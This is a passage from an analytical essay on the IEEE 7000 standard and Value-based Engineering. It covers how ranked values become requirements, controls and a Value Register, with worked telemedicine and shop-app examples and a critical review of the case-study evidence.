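Stakeholders rarely describe the whole of a value, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy, a step called conceptual analysis that VBE takes from VSD. In the telemedicine case, the analyst could use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to add demonstrators of privacy that the patients had missed, such as data quality and the ability to take the data to another provider. According to Winkler, the team does a first round of this analysis before ranking the values and a deeper one afterward.

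### The seven ranking criteria

The team then presents the clusters to executives and stakeholder representatives, who put them in order of importance. The order will later decide what developers work on first. Clause 8 gives seven criteria for it, here in paraphrase:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system benefits society and does no unnecessary harm.
2. The organization does not treat people merely as a means to an end.
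3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own personal principles.
4. The priorities respect the organization's stated ethical principles, if it has any.
5. The organization can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organization takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

Winkler doesn't see how the first criterion helps rank individual values. Most of the criteria only check whether a finished ranking is acceptable, so a ranking with privacy at the top and another with helpfulness at the top could both pass.

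Where the criteria don't settle the order, an annex offers five principles from Scheler. A value ranks higher if it lasts longer, is harder to divide, depends less on other values, gives deeper satisfaction and depends less on a particular bearer. By these principles, happiness ranks above convenience. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) used the principles to place respect among doctors above the efficiency of a referral database, because one can always ask what efficiency is good for.

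The older customers in the shop considered privacy secondary as long as they got help in return for their location data, so stakeholders ranking the values on this basis would put helpfulness first. But law and international agreements protect privacy. When the organization compares its ranking with them, it moves privacy up, either above helpfulness or at least far enough to make the app legal.

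### Could a bad organization conform?

IEEE 7000 has no list of values that every system must respect. An annex lists typical ethical values, but only for information, and Value Leads are supposed to keep such lists from steering the team. Critics can therefore object that the process is neutral about values, so an organization with bad values could follow every step.

Suppose a government agency wants to use location tracking to follow dissidents, and names public order as its core value. Its leaders could accept responsibility under their own principles, and the ranking would suit the agency's mission and code of conduct, so the project could meet the third, fourth and fifth criteria. The first two should stop it, but the agency itself judges whether it is using people merely as a means, and the stakeholders will object only if some of them are dissidents or are willing to speak for them.

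The standard's defenders reply that outside norms come in when the values are ranked. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) mention laws, human rights agreements and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In their earlier article, they call legally recognized principles the outermost boundary for what a company may do. *How Value based Engineering is Life Engineering* also makes an exception for a few "hygiene factors", such as privacy, security and reliability, which matter in any responsible design.

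This works for the shop app, at least in Europe, where a retailer must follow data protection law however it ranks its values. It works less well where the law is weak, and hardly at all where the law itself is the problem. The organization can still turn to human rights agreements, but under the seventh criterion it only has to consider such guidelines and can then set them aside. The law would bind the retailer even without IEEE 7000, but the ranking makes the team deal with legal limits before it builds anything.

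Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) also want organizations to be ready to abandon a product on ethical grounds, which would answer the objection if bad organizations did it. But according to the standard, as quoted by Winkler, the process "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because much depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who apply it. The objection is therefore correct, and the process is mainly useful to organizations that already want to do the right thing but don't know how.

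### Who controls the outcome

Even a well-meaning organization has its own interests. It selects the stakeholders, and its executives take part in the ranking and commit the organization to the result. Three of the seven criteria refer to its leaders, its principles or its mission.

In the telemedicine case, the researchers spread the 14 clusters on a table and discussed them with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the service a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult diagnoses. The chief executive preferred equality, which meant a leaner service that passed patients on to specialists quickly. Equality is a respectable value and may have been the right choice, but the chief executive decided which value would shape the business.

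It makes sense to involve executives because engineers can't change a business model and, without a decision from the top, would repeat the same arguments during development. As checks on the process, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) also propose that executives publicly endorse the priorities under their own names and that the wider group of stakeholders broadly support them, so that nobody imposes a ranking by "brute force". Stakeholders should also be free to question claims on equal terms, and the organization should collect their feedback after launch.

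These checks would help, but the seven criteria preserve only part of them. The first criterion gives stakeholders a say on whether the system is good for society, but they could agree that it is and still disagree with the order of the values. A further weakness, according to Winkler, is that the managers responsible for an activity approve what the project discloses about it, and stakeholders receive information according to their interest and "need to know". A stakeholder might never learn that their concern has dropped to the bottom of the list. An organization acting in good faith can correct for all this, for instance by letting an advocacy group choose its own representative, but the criteria don't require it to.

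### Privacy against helpfulness

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that the process doesn't trade core values off against each other. The idea comes from Scheler, who held that values form a natural hierarchy and that acting ethically means choosing the higher over the lower. People can disagree about priorities, but the values do not conflict. Value sensitive design (VSD), by contrast, accepts tensions between values and tries to balance them. If parents want to see their teenage children on a map and the children want independence, a VSD team might design the map to show a child's location only with the child's approval.

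Winkler suggests that refusing to trade values off may prevent lazy compromises, in which a team weakens both requirements. For example, the shop app could send a customer's location only when she presses the help button. She would get help without the shop knowing where she was for the rest of her visit. A team that assumed from the start that customers must give up privacy to get help might not have looked for this design.

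But the button covers only one of the demonstrators. The app needs customers' location all the time to guide them around the shop, though it might keep the data on the phone. To reach customers even faster, staff would have to see where they are before they call, which would reduce their privacy. Ranking privacy above helpfulness doesn't settle this, because the ranking doesn't specify how much help the shop should give up for how much privacy. If privacy always took priority, staff could never see anyone's location, and the shop would have to remove the button.

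Spiekermann and Winkler avoid that conclusion by letting privacy rank just high enough for the app to comply with the law. In practice, this sets a minimum level of privacy and lets the shop be as helpful as it likes above it. That policy is sensible, but it is also a trade-off. They wrote in their 2020 article that values sometimes conflict and that engineers must then make a trade-off in ranking them.

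Scheler's principles don't settle the matter either. The standard's examples are easy ones, such as dignity against amusement, whereas privacy and helpfulness are both worth having for their own sake. The ranking also hides a disagreement between people. The older customers said they would gladly share their location in exchange for help. A team that puts privacy first overrules them, perhaps rightly, and should have to explain why.

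Other researchers look for such conflicts. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses the IEEE 7000 criteria as a basis for resolving conflicts between values, which is close to the use that Spiekermann and Winkler reject. In its example, factory workers are not allowed to opt out of location tracking, because the system has to warn them when they enter a dangerous area.

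*HM-Req* (2026) calculates a conflict score from the distance between stakeholders' values on an established psychological map of 56 values. One monitoring requirement scored 0.55 between a shop-floor worker and a manager. The team can use high scores to decide where to start negotiating, but a high score doesn't make a requirement unacceptable. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects conflicts automatically once engineers have turned the values into formal rules, and tries it on a network of medical body sensors.

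Conflicts can also help a team find values. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025), which cites the joint edition of IEEE 7000, starts with cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value. The designers then search a model of the system for conflicts, refine the assumptions with stakeholder feedback, and keep watching for new conflicts once the system is running.

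A team could add a step like this to IEEE 7000 before the ranking. The retailer would write down that continuous tracking lets staff reach customers sooner but also exposes their movements, and give its reasons for accepting or refusing the tracking. Stakeholders could argue with those reasons, which is hard to do with a list that only ranks privacy above helpfulness.

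## How a ranked value becomes a requirement and a control

Developers can't build a system from a ranked list of values alone. If privacy ranks first, they still have to work out what the consent screen should do and how anyone could check that it does so. Clauses 9 to 11 of IEEE 7000 cover this step in only nine pages, so much of the practical detail comes from Value-based Engineering (VBE).

| Clause | Input | Tasks | Output |
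|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Ethical requirements definition | Ranked core values and their demonstrators | Derive requirements from each demonstrator and set thresholds for them | Ethical value requirements (EVRs) |
| 10. Ethical risk-based design | EVRs | Find out what could stop the system from meeting each EVR and choose countermeasures | Controls, and a record of the risk that remains |
| 11. Transparency management | Decisions and results from the other processes | Record them and inform stakeholders | An up-to-date Value Register and information for stakeholders |

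The clause numbers come from the joint ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, and the other columns follow VBE. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) refer to risk-based design as section 9, but it is clause 10 in the published standard.

### From demonstrator to requirement

An EVR is an organizational or technical requirement that serves a value the team has found relevant to the system. The team derives at least one from each pair of a core value and a demonstrator. For the telemedicine start-up, privacy was a core value and informed consent one of its demonstrators. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) suggest four EVRs for this pair:

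- The service gives patients a meaningful and comprehensive description of what it does with their data.
- Patients give their consent truly voluntarily.
- Patients can easily find the option to decline.
- The service takes measures to keep patients from agreeing to something they don't understand.

These are more specific than "informed consent", but a company could still claim to meet them with a poor design. Its lawyers might consider a ten-page policy a comprehensive description, though most patients would stop reading on the first page. Spiekermann and Winkler complain that many European companies treat the consent required by data protection law in this way, using long legal texts or forms that cover half the screen until the user agrees.

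They therefore recommend that the organization agree with its stakeholders on a minimum threshold for each EVR and record it in the Value Register. Testers and certifiers can later check the system against that threshold. If a company waits until the product is almost finished to set the threshold, it will be tempted to choose one the product already meets.

Some EVRs have no obvious metric. A team can count how many patients understand a consent form, but it can't easily measure whether they agree voluntarily. If the service is the only way to see a doctor that night, a patient may understand the form and still feel unable to refuse. The team could measure something related, such as whether patients who refuse still get an appointment, but it might then focus on improving that number and forget about the pressure patients feel to agree.

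The same concept can also be a demonstrator in one analysis and an EVR in another. Confidentiality can be a demonstrator of the core value of security, but in the telemedicine case Spiekermann and Winkler treat security as a demonstrator of privacy, and confidentiality becomes an EVR. Either version works if the chain ends in something the team can test, but it makes little sense to compare two organizations by counting their EVRs.

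### Three paths from an EVR

Some EVRs need only organizational action, such as hiring enough staff to answer calls from the shop app's help button. The telemedicine start-up wanted to promote equality, and all five example EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) give for this value were organizational. The company had to find specialists who would treat poor patients at an affordable price, because otherwise its database would list only doctors those patients couldn't afford. Managers act on organizational EVRs directly, so they need the output of clause 9 as much as the developers do.

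Most EVRs that involve technology take the second path. The team identifies threats, which are things that could stop the system from meeting the EVR. For each threat it then specifies a control, which is a requirement that counters the threat. Suppose the shop's EVR is that staff reach a customer within two minutes of a call. One threat is that the location signal is weak in the fitting rooms, and a control would be for the app to ask the customer which room she is in.

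Spiekermann and Winkler advise teams on this path to write personas for indirect stakeholders as well as users. For example, writing a persona for doctors who recommend specialists would lead the team to ask whether those doctors want to remain anonymous. The team combines the controls with the ordinary functional requirements in one prototype, tests it with people inside and outside the company, and then releases a first version in a test market.

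The third path adds an impact assessment. It applies when a failure could harm someone's life or health, when the law gives a value special protection, or when a regulator demands an assessment. The team first asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the system didn't meet the EVR, and uses the answer to rate how much protection the EVR needs. It then considers how likely each threat is and chooses controls strict enough for that likelihood and the possible damage. Finally, it documents the residual risk that remains with the controls in place. This path can be expensive, because a company may have to rebuild components that it or others developed without such an analysis.

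The method comes from fields such as security and safety, where engineers can often estimate how likely a failure is. Spiekermann and Winkler wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet tried to generalize it to all kinds of values. There are no failure rates for a value such as respect among doctors, so the two consider it enough to judge whether a threat is realistic. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the team's imagination and honesty, and a team in a hurry can call an awkward threat unrealistic.

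A team can usually rephrase positive values to fit a threat-based method. For helpfulness, the threat is that a customer can't find anyone to help her, and the control is the big green button. Once developers have built a control, it becomes a value disposition of the system.

### An illustration: consent to share health records

In the following example, the chain from privacy to informed consent comes from Spiekermann and Winkler, but the threshold, threats, controls and test results are invented for illustration.

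A telemedicine service wants to send patients' records to specialists. It has ranked equality first and privacy second. From the demonstrator "informed consent", the team derives the ethical value requirement (EVR) that patients can easily make an informed choice to allow or refuse the transfer. To meet the team's threshold, at least 90% of new users must be able to state, right after deciding, which records the service will send and to whom.

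Because the service handles health data, the team takes the third path. A patient who agrees without understanding might find out that a specialist in her small town has read about her old psychiatric diagnosis. She can't undo this, so the team rates the possible damage as high.

The team finds two realistic threats. The first, which it considers very likely, is that patients will accept a long text without reading it. As a control, the team limits the consent screen to 80 words, has it name the specialist and list the records, and puts the full policy one tap away. The second threat is that the design will steer patients towards accepting, because the company earns a fee for each referral. The control is to make the accept and refuse buttons the same size and let patients who refuse still book the specialist and bring their records themselves.

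To test the first control, the team recruits 200 people who have never used the service, and 164 of them (82%) answer correctly. Many of the others thought that "medical history" meant the notes from that day's consultation. The team replaces the phrase with the names of the documents and repeats the test with 200 new people. This time 186 (93%) answer correctly, which is above the threshold. For the second control, a tester confirms that refusing takes no more taps than accepting and doesn't block the booking.

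With 200 participants, the 93% result has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true share could be slightly below 90%. Only 29 of the 40 participants over 75 (72.5%) answered correctly, compared with 157 of the other 160 (98%). Because the company ranks equality first, the team adds a spoken explanation and a separate threshold for older patients.

Even a system that meets the threshold will fail some people. If 10,000 new patients use the service in a year, a threshold of 90% allows up to 1,000 of them to decide without understanding the transfer. The team reduces the risk by waiting 24 hours before sending any records and reminding patients that they can change their minds. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting rows of the register could look like this:

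| Number | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Privacy |
| 2.1 | Demonstrator | Informed consent |
| 2.1.1 | EVR | Patients can give or refuse consent to the transfer of records in an easy and informed way. Threshold: 90% of new users know which records go to whom |
| 2.1.1-T1 | Threat | Patients accept a long text without reading it. Damage high, likelihood high |
| 2.1.1-C1 | Control for T1 | Screen of at most 80 words that names the specialist and lists the records |
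| 2.1.1-T2 | Threat | The design steers patients towards accepting. Damage high, likelihood medium |
| 2.1.1-C2 | Control for T2 | Buttons of equal size; patients who refuse can still book |
| 2.1.1-V1 | Test | Second round: 93% overall, 72.5% of participants over 75. Spoken explanation added, retest due |
| 2.1.1-R1 | Residual risk | Some patients will agree without understanding. 24-hour delay and reminder added; head of product to sign after the retest |

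### The Value Register and the case for ethics

The numbers let a reader follow the chain in both directions. An auditor can start from privacy and find what the company built to protect it. A developer who wants to enlarge the "yes" button can look up control C2 and see why the buttons are the same size. The team can also carry the numbering into the product roadmap and later see whether it postponed the controls in favour of other features.

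Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) want the register to record not only the chain but also who took part and where stakeholders agreed or disagreed about individual demonstrators and EVRs. Executives endorse the value priorities, and engineers should also sign for the level of risk they accept when they choose a control. Spiekermann and Winkler cite Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that gave misleading emission figures. They also expect people to take more care over decisions they sign. If nobody is willing to sign, the team has a good reason to reconsider.

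Signatures may also make people less candid. An engineer who expects auditors to read the register might leave out a threat that the company has no money to address, which would make the register look better than a complete one.

Spiekermann and Winkler go too far when they call the register objective proof that engineers intended to do good, because it proves only that the team wrote certain things down. They also suggest measuring an organization's "ethical maturity" by the number of core value clusters its design addresses, but a team could raise that number by dividing its values more finely. They concede that people perceive the same system differently and that an organization can't show a product to be ethical with numbers alone. They recommend that organizations also collect users' accounts of their experiences.

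Annex I of the standard covers a further document, the "case for ethics". The name recalls the safety case used in industries such as rail, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A case for ethics on this model would use the register as evidence that the controls are sufficient. In the consent example, the team would have to justify choosing 90% and explain what it did for older patients. An outsider could then dispute the team's reasoning as well as look up the register's entries. The two-page annex is informative, so it adds no requirements.

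### After the launch

In VBE, the register stays in use after the product is on the market. According to Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), the organization records whether the values appear as planned. If they don't, or if an unexpected harm appears, the team writes new EVRs and repeats the risk analysis.

The standard's scope ends with design (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), and none of its five processes covers running the system. Suppose a year after the launch the company adds new partners and the text on the consent screen grows to 300 words. The test from before the launch would still be in the register, but it would no longer describe what patients see. The team would have to decide for itself how often to repeat the test and who should do it. A company with a legal duty to monitor its product would need a further procedure.

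*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compares several frameworks and rates the 7000 series as covering data and training fully, but deployment and monitoring only partly. The rating for training is generous to IEEE 7000, which gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms. The lower rating for the later stages is fair, though other methods have the same weakness. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (Treude, Baltes and Cheong, 2026) cites systematic reviews of research on human values in software engineering that found growing interest in requirements and design but limited support for implementation and later stages.

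### Suppliers

A team can only specify controls for systems it can change or at least inspect. If the telemedicine company's video provider records consultations without disclosing it, the consent screen is misleading even if patients fully understand it.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) use categories from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 to describe how much control a company has over its partners' systems. In a directed arrangement, the partners' systems normally serve one central purpose under common management. In an acknowledged arrangement, the partners stay independent but agree on joint objectives and name people responsible for them. In both cases, the company still needs the access it sought when it described the system.

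Customers have little influence over ordinary cloud services. Much of today's software consists of ready-made modules, and Spiekermann and Winkler cite an estimate that less than 30% of software is custom-built. Many modules are proprietary, so buyers can't inspect them, and even with access they may lack the time or knowledge to understand them. Some suppliers also want personal data or access to customers as part of the deal.

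If no supplier is open enough, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) expect the organization to build the component itself. A large company may be able to do this or use its buying power to get better terms. The telemedicine start-up had a budget for five people and could not have written its own video software. A company in that position could record the supplier as a threat and the lack of access as a residual risk, which would be honest but would not make patients safer.

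### Agile teams and coding agents

Many software teams work in "sprints" of a few weeks and revise their plans after each one. With Value-based Engineering, they have to think longer in advance and write more down. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) admit that this requires "some backpedaling" from agile methods and will probably raise costs. They designed the second path to be compatible with agile work and say a company could simply add its low-risk EVRs to its existing development process.

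Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer explain how to do this in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*. Agile teams describe features in "user stories", which state who wants what and for which benefit. The paper adds to each story the values that the feature promotes and those that the team accepts it will reduce. In the telemedicine service, a patient might want the company to send her records to the specialist so that she doesn't have to repeat tests. The extended story would add that this promotes her health and reduces her privacy.

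This format makes the team state a trade-off each time it adds a feature, although Spiekermann and Winkler reject trade-offs between core values in principle.

In Zimmermann and colleagues' method, the team also holds an ethical review of what it has built. Members ask whether the acceptance tests included the EVRs and whether the system passed. When the tests include EVRs, a feature that misses its threshold counts as unfinished, just as it would if it crashed. Members also ask whether they would let their closest relatives use the new features.

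Other parts of the standard are harder to fit into agile work. Zimmermann and colleagues found no direct agile counterpart to transparency management, and risk-based design happens only implicitly. To attract agile teams, they left out parts of the standard and made some of its concepts optional, so a team could use their method without conforming to IEEE 7000.

The evidence for the method is thin. Two of the three researchers tried an early version on their own projects. All three then spent half a day applying a revised version to an invented same-day delivery service. They had trouble with scale, time and conflicting interests among stakeholders. They also haven't shown that a team without their knowledge of the standard could use the method.

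AI coding agents now do part of the work in many teams, so they need to be given the ethical value requirements (EVRs) too. Developers often put instructions for these agents in a file called AGENTS.md, stored with the project's code. More than 60,000 open-source projects use this format. Treude and colleagues inspected 25 projects whose files seemed to include ethical guidance and chose six as examples.

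One file told the agent to follow "all guidelines for ethical AI", which is as vague as the principles that IEEE 7000 was supposed to improve on. Another supplied names from different cultures and told the agent to check whether people with the same qualifications got different outcomes. That instruction works much like an EVR with a test. The six examples can't show how common either kind is, and Treude and colleagues leave open whether agents obey such instructions. A team could put an EVR and its register number in the file, but it would still have to test what the agent produces.

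### General-purpose AI

The standard assumes that the team knows who will use the system and in what setting. A company that trains a general-purpose language model doesn't know this, because its customers may use the model for anything from homework to medical advice. The standard predates ChatGPT by more than a year, and its two-page annex on control over AI systems is only informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

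Neither the model's developer nor the organization that adapts it to a particular purpose can complete the whole chain from value to control alone. The adapting organization is the natural one to carry out the analysis, as Spiekermann and Winkler advise for other general technology, but it usually can't change the model itself. Only the developer can do that, and it doesn't know the setting.

*The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* illustrates what the adapting organization can do. It studies a career-counselling chatbot that a European public employment service built on ChatGPT. The public criticized the chatbot soon after its launch in early 2024. The researchers, who included Spiekermann, started with 16,908 conversations and narrowed them down to 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness or financial trouble. They examined the chatbot's 593 answers in these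 conversations and identified nine core values and 32 ways the answers undermined them.

Attentivity, here meaning keeping track of what the user has said, had the most problems, in about 26% of cases. For example, the chatbot suggested teaching to someone who no longer wanted to be a teacher. Clarity had the fewest, in about 6%. Factual errors were less frequent than attentivity problems but could do more damage, so a team that ranked problems only by frequency would get its priorities wrong.

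The public had complained mainly about gender bias, which the researchers traced to several failures, such as assuming that a user interested in nursing was a woman. A team could write and test a separate EVR for each failure, whereas a single requirement to "avoid bias" would have been too vague to fix them.

Many of the proposed remedies are controls that the employment service could apply itself, without a new model. It could define the right level of formality in the chatbot's instructions, correct the databases the chatbot takes facts from, and add software that tracks what users have said. The service would depend on the supplier to fix failures inside the model, and the supplier might also replace the model, making earlier test results obsolete.

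The study used VBE's scheme of values but not the later steps, so it set no thresholds and tested no controls. Its figures come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A threshold for a language model would have to be a rate, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. The service could require, for instance, that no more than one answer in a hundred contradicts something the user has said, and measure this on a fresh sample of conversations every month. Since the researchers could only find these problems by reading real conversations, much of the work that IEEE 7000 places before design would have to continue after launch.

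## What the case studies show about its effect on designs

A company that uses IEEE 7000 has to consult stakeholders, rank values and write requirements before it builds anything. This work is justified only if it makes the product better. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from Spiekermann's university in Vienna, where she and her doctoral students tried out parts of VBE with students and a few organizations.

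### Two tasks for 71 students

Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) took their main figures from a working paper on a study that Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) later published in full in *The Power of Ethics*. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app that organizes bike couriers for restaurants, and 24 on a smart teddy bear for children. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a real telemedicine start-up, which its chief executive presented to them live.

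All of them did two tasks on the same product. After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, they wrote a product roadmap, a plan of the features a company intends to add over time. They considered new technology, competitors and what users presumably wanted. Several weeks later, after six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, they answered VBE's three questions about the product and suggested features in response. Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea from the ethical analysis only if it was not already in the participant's roadmap. The averages below treat each telemedicine team as one participant.

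| Average per participant | Product roadmap | Ethical analysis (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of stakeholders mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Share of participants who had the typical idea | 70% | 40% |

The kinds of ideas differed too. More than 60% of the value ideas in the roadmaps were technical, such as ease of use or security, while about half of those in the ethical analysis concerned individuals, such as how much free time or control a person has. The virtue ethics question produced 44 of the 47 virtues the students named across the three products. It led them to ask whether constant online access to a doctor would make patients impatient, and whether a child used to a digital companion would have less courage without it.

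Just over 1% of the value ideas in the students' ethical analysis concerned the environment, and the only environmental value they found was a greener city with bikes instead of motorized delivery. Nobody mentioned the electronic waste from a teddy bear full of sensors. The standard's ranking criteria include the environment, but teams can apply them only to concerns they have already raised.

### The claim of ten times more harms

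Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that VBE detects ten times more harms than today's ordinary development approaches, but the published data don't support this ratio. The students listed no harms in their roadmaps and an average of ten in the ethical analysis, and a ratio can't be calculated from a baseline of zero.

The zero is also little evidence of what companies miss, because the instructions for the roadmap were to give product ideas, whereas those for the ethical analysis were explicitly to identify harms. Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmaps as the baseline because companies rely on them, citing an industry survey in which 89% of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities. But a company may also have lawyers, security testers and people who interview users, who all look for problems. A comparison with ordinary development would have to include their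 work.

The students also had more help with the ethical analysis. They had already thought about the product once, had received six more hours of teaching, and looked at it from three angles instead of one. Removing repeated ideas doesn't correct for these advantages. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomize the order of the tasks and advise caution with their statistical tests, although all the differences were highly significant.

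The roadmaps depended heavily on the instructions, which changed for the telemedicine teams. Before writing their roadmaps, these teams had to list the people the service would affect. They mentioned 3.9 groups of stakeholders on average, compared with 1.4 for the courier app and 1.6 for the teddy bear. *Bridging ethics and technology design* (Bednar, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the same data, suggests that such a list may help whichever method a team uses. Asking teams to list possible harms might have improved the roadmaps in the same way.

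Two coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into 272 categories and marked each effect as positive, negative or neutral. For the courier app and the teddy bear, they first worked independently, reaching moderate to good agreement (a kappa of 0.65 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), and then settled their differences by discussion. Nobody rated the quality of the ideas, and the coders did not judge whether a harm was likely or serious, so an exhausted courier and a doctor who envies a colleague's rating each count as one harm. Bednar and Spiekermann explain that they had too many ideas for expert ratings and that any value idea could matter later in the process.

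### Who the stakeholders were

Spiekermann and Winkler also wrote in 2022 that each "stakeholder" identified 16 to 19 values on average across three case studies. This matches the published averages of 19.4 for the courier app, 16.1 for the teddy bear and 18.9 for telemedicine. But students, not couriers, parents or patients, came up with these values, and the telemedicine figure is for a team of about two people.

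The 2022 article reports that students identified 54 unique value violations and 63 positive values for the telemedicine start-up. The published study doesn't contain either number. It reports 177 adverse effects for the same product, probably because it counts a harm once for each team that named it.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) attribute the 467 effects they count to "stakeholder representatives", but these seem to have been the students as well. Bednar reports that 54.2% of the effects the students noted for the telemedicine service were beneficial, the same share as in the 2020 count. If the representatives were students, the case shows what business-school students imagine patients and doctors would care about, and real patients might have raised fewer or different concerns.

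### From finding harms to acting on them

A longer list of harms is useful only if it changes what people do. Bednar has some evidence on whether it does, because the students also suggested features and decided whether they would invest in the product.

The teams proposed 12 product features on average in the roadmap and another 24 in the ethical analysis. The increase was largest for telemedicine, where a new online form let the teams attach several features to each value, which may explain part of the increase. Nobody built the features or checked whether they would work.

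Around 90% of the students working on the courier app and the teddy bear were willing to invest after the roadmap, but only about 50% to 60% were by the end of the ethical analysis. Those who decided against investing had generally found more harms relative to benefits than the others.

By contrast, 13 of the 18 telemedicine teams would have invested after the roadmap and 15 at the end, even though 16 of the 18 had found harms in all three parts of the ethical analysis. In the final decision, each team judged a version with its own improvements, so it could reasonably approve that version despite the harms it had found in the original. But many teams gave reasons that had little to do with the improvements. One had listed 11 harms and eight benefits in its virtue ethics analysis but cited only the benefits to justify investing. Another pointed to the "big opportunity" of being early in a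 revolution in medicine. Two teams refused throughout, mostly for commercial reasons.

Bednar calls this a "pro-technology innovation bias" and suspects that the chief executive's presentation contributed to it. If one talk can have this effect on students with no stake in the company, founders and investors will probably find it even harder to change their minds in response to a list of harms.

In a follow-up study, 31 other participants each analysed the courier app using only one of the three ethical theories. Before the analysis, 21 would have invested in the app, but only ten would have afterwards. When they considered a version with their own improvements, about 90% were willing to invest. The process is supposed to work this way, with the team finding a problem, changing the design and then going ahead. However, the participants were judging their own improvements, which no courier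 ever tried.

### A start-up and a platform for young people

*A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) is a separate case study of the telemedicine start-up, which was planning to launch in Austria and worked with the university from mid-2018 to early 2019.

By then the company had settled its business purpose, and Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) concede that this limited management's willingness to change it. The chief executive, who put equality first, already believed that every patient should have access to good specialists. The analysis may have given him a better idea of what equality required, but it didn't change the company's direction.

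Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that organizations should start using the method as early as possible. They say it can also work for existing systems if the organization is prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis often calls for a different technical architecture. This advice is sensible, but it makes the method harder to test, because the method's supporters can say the team started too late if a project doesn't change.

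Yoma, a platform supported by UNICEF, is closer to a finished product. As UNDP describes it, young people open an account with minimal data, fill in a digital CV and sign up for free courses and job opportunities, which they complete on partners' platforms. Values such as privacy and fairness matter because a mistake in a digital CV could keep someone from getting a job.

Spiekermann interviewed Yoma's chief technology officer in 2021, after the project had tried VBE. The officer said the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would definitely use it again. He particularly liked that it directed attention to stakeholders instead of what he called the "founder-mentality".

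This is a favourable opinion from someone who had used the method in practice, but the percentage isn't a measurement. It refers to how people design a system, so it could mean more meetings and documents as easily as different features. It is also unclear what it is a percentage of. The interviewer had developed the method, which makes it harder for the interviewee to be critical.

Yoma could provide better evidence. According to IXO World's *UNICEF South Africa Selects IXO to Deliver Next-Generation Youth Employment Marketplace*, UNICEF South Africa has hired a technology company to build a marketplace within Yoma to connect 16,600 young Africans to green jobs. If the project kept a Value Register in 2021, researchers could check which of the register's requirements are still in the platform and ask users whether they notice any benefit.

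### A randomized test of the wording

Winkler avoided several weaknesses of the earlier study in an online experiment with 293 participants in spring 2020. They had to imagine that only one navigation app was on the market and write down what its developers should never forget. Winkler randomly assigned each participant instructions asking for goals, needs, "human values" as defined in Value Sensitive Design, "material values" in Scheler's sense, or user requirements.

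Two coders turned the answers into 89 requirements without knowing which instructions each participant had received. Another 162 people then rated the requirements for their likely effects on individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the long-term use of the app.

The wording made little difference. Participants asked for material values produced fewer requirements about what the app should do (2.2 on average, compared with 3.4 for those asked for goals). Those asked for human values wrote slightly more original requirements about qualities such as reliability, with an originality score of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for those asked for user requirements. Neither wording produced requirements that the raters considered better for individuals, society or the environment. The raters scored requirements based on human values slightly lower for the economy than those based on user requirements.

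Winkler calls the results inconclusive. Participants spent an average of less than five minutes on the task and never saw the three ethical questions, so the experiment didn't test the whole process. It suggests, though, that a company gains little by replacing the word "goals" with "values" in its usual workshops. Winkler's conclusion that the parts of a method have to work together is plausible, but a short experiment on one part can't confirm it.

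### Applications outside the university

Some people outside the Vienna group have also used the standard. In IEEE Europe's interview *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, who heads requirements engineering at the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut, describes one project. The client, Austria's largest private education provider, needed new business software with an AI assistant. The consultants expected ethical concerns, so they applied IEEE 7000 in a series of workshops at the start. They also involved the client's works council, which represents its employees.

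Schröder says that the workshops helped the team find risks and blind spots, question the business model, and gain the trust of future users. The client valued them as a place to talk openly about worries and wishes, which is a benefit for software that employees will have to use every day. But Schröder doesn't name any feature that the team changed as a result, and the system was still in development. The consultancy also plans to use the standard in further projects, and IEEE publishes it, so both have an interest in reporting good results.

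Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) used interviews to study how the standard was made and first adopted. Users can say what they find difficult or helpful, but they can't know how the product would have turned out without the standard. The half-day trial of an agile version of the process can't show this either, because it used an invented delivery service.

The study of the career-counselling chatbot examined a product in real use, though only after its launch. It showed that VBE's scheme of values can help diagnose a poor design, but did not show that the scheme would have prevented one.

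It is also hard to know how many organizations use IEEE 7000, because they can apply it without telling IEEE. Download figures would include readers who never use it, and a count of certificates would leave out organizations that use it without seeking certification. A better measure would be the number of released products whose teams maintained a Value Register until launch.

### What a convincing trial would measure

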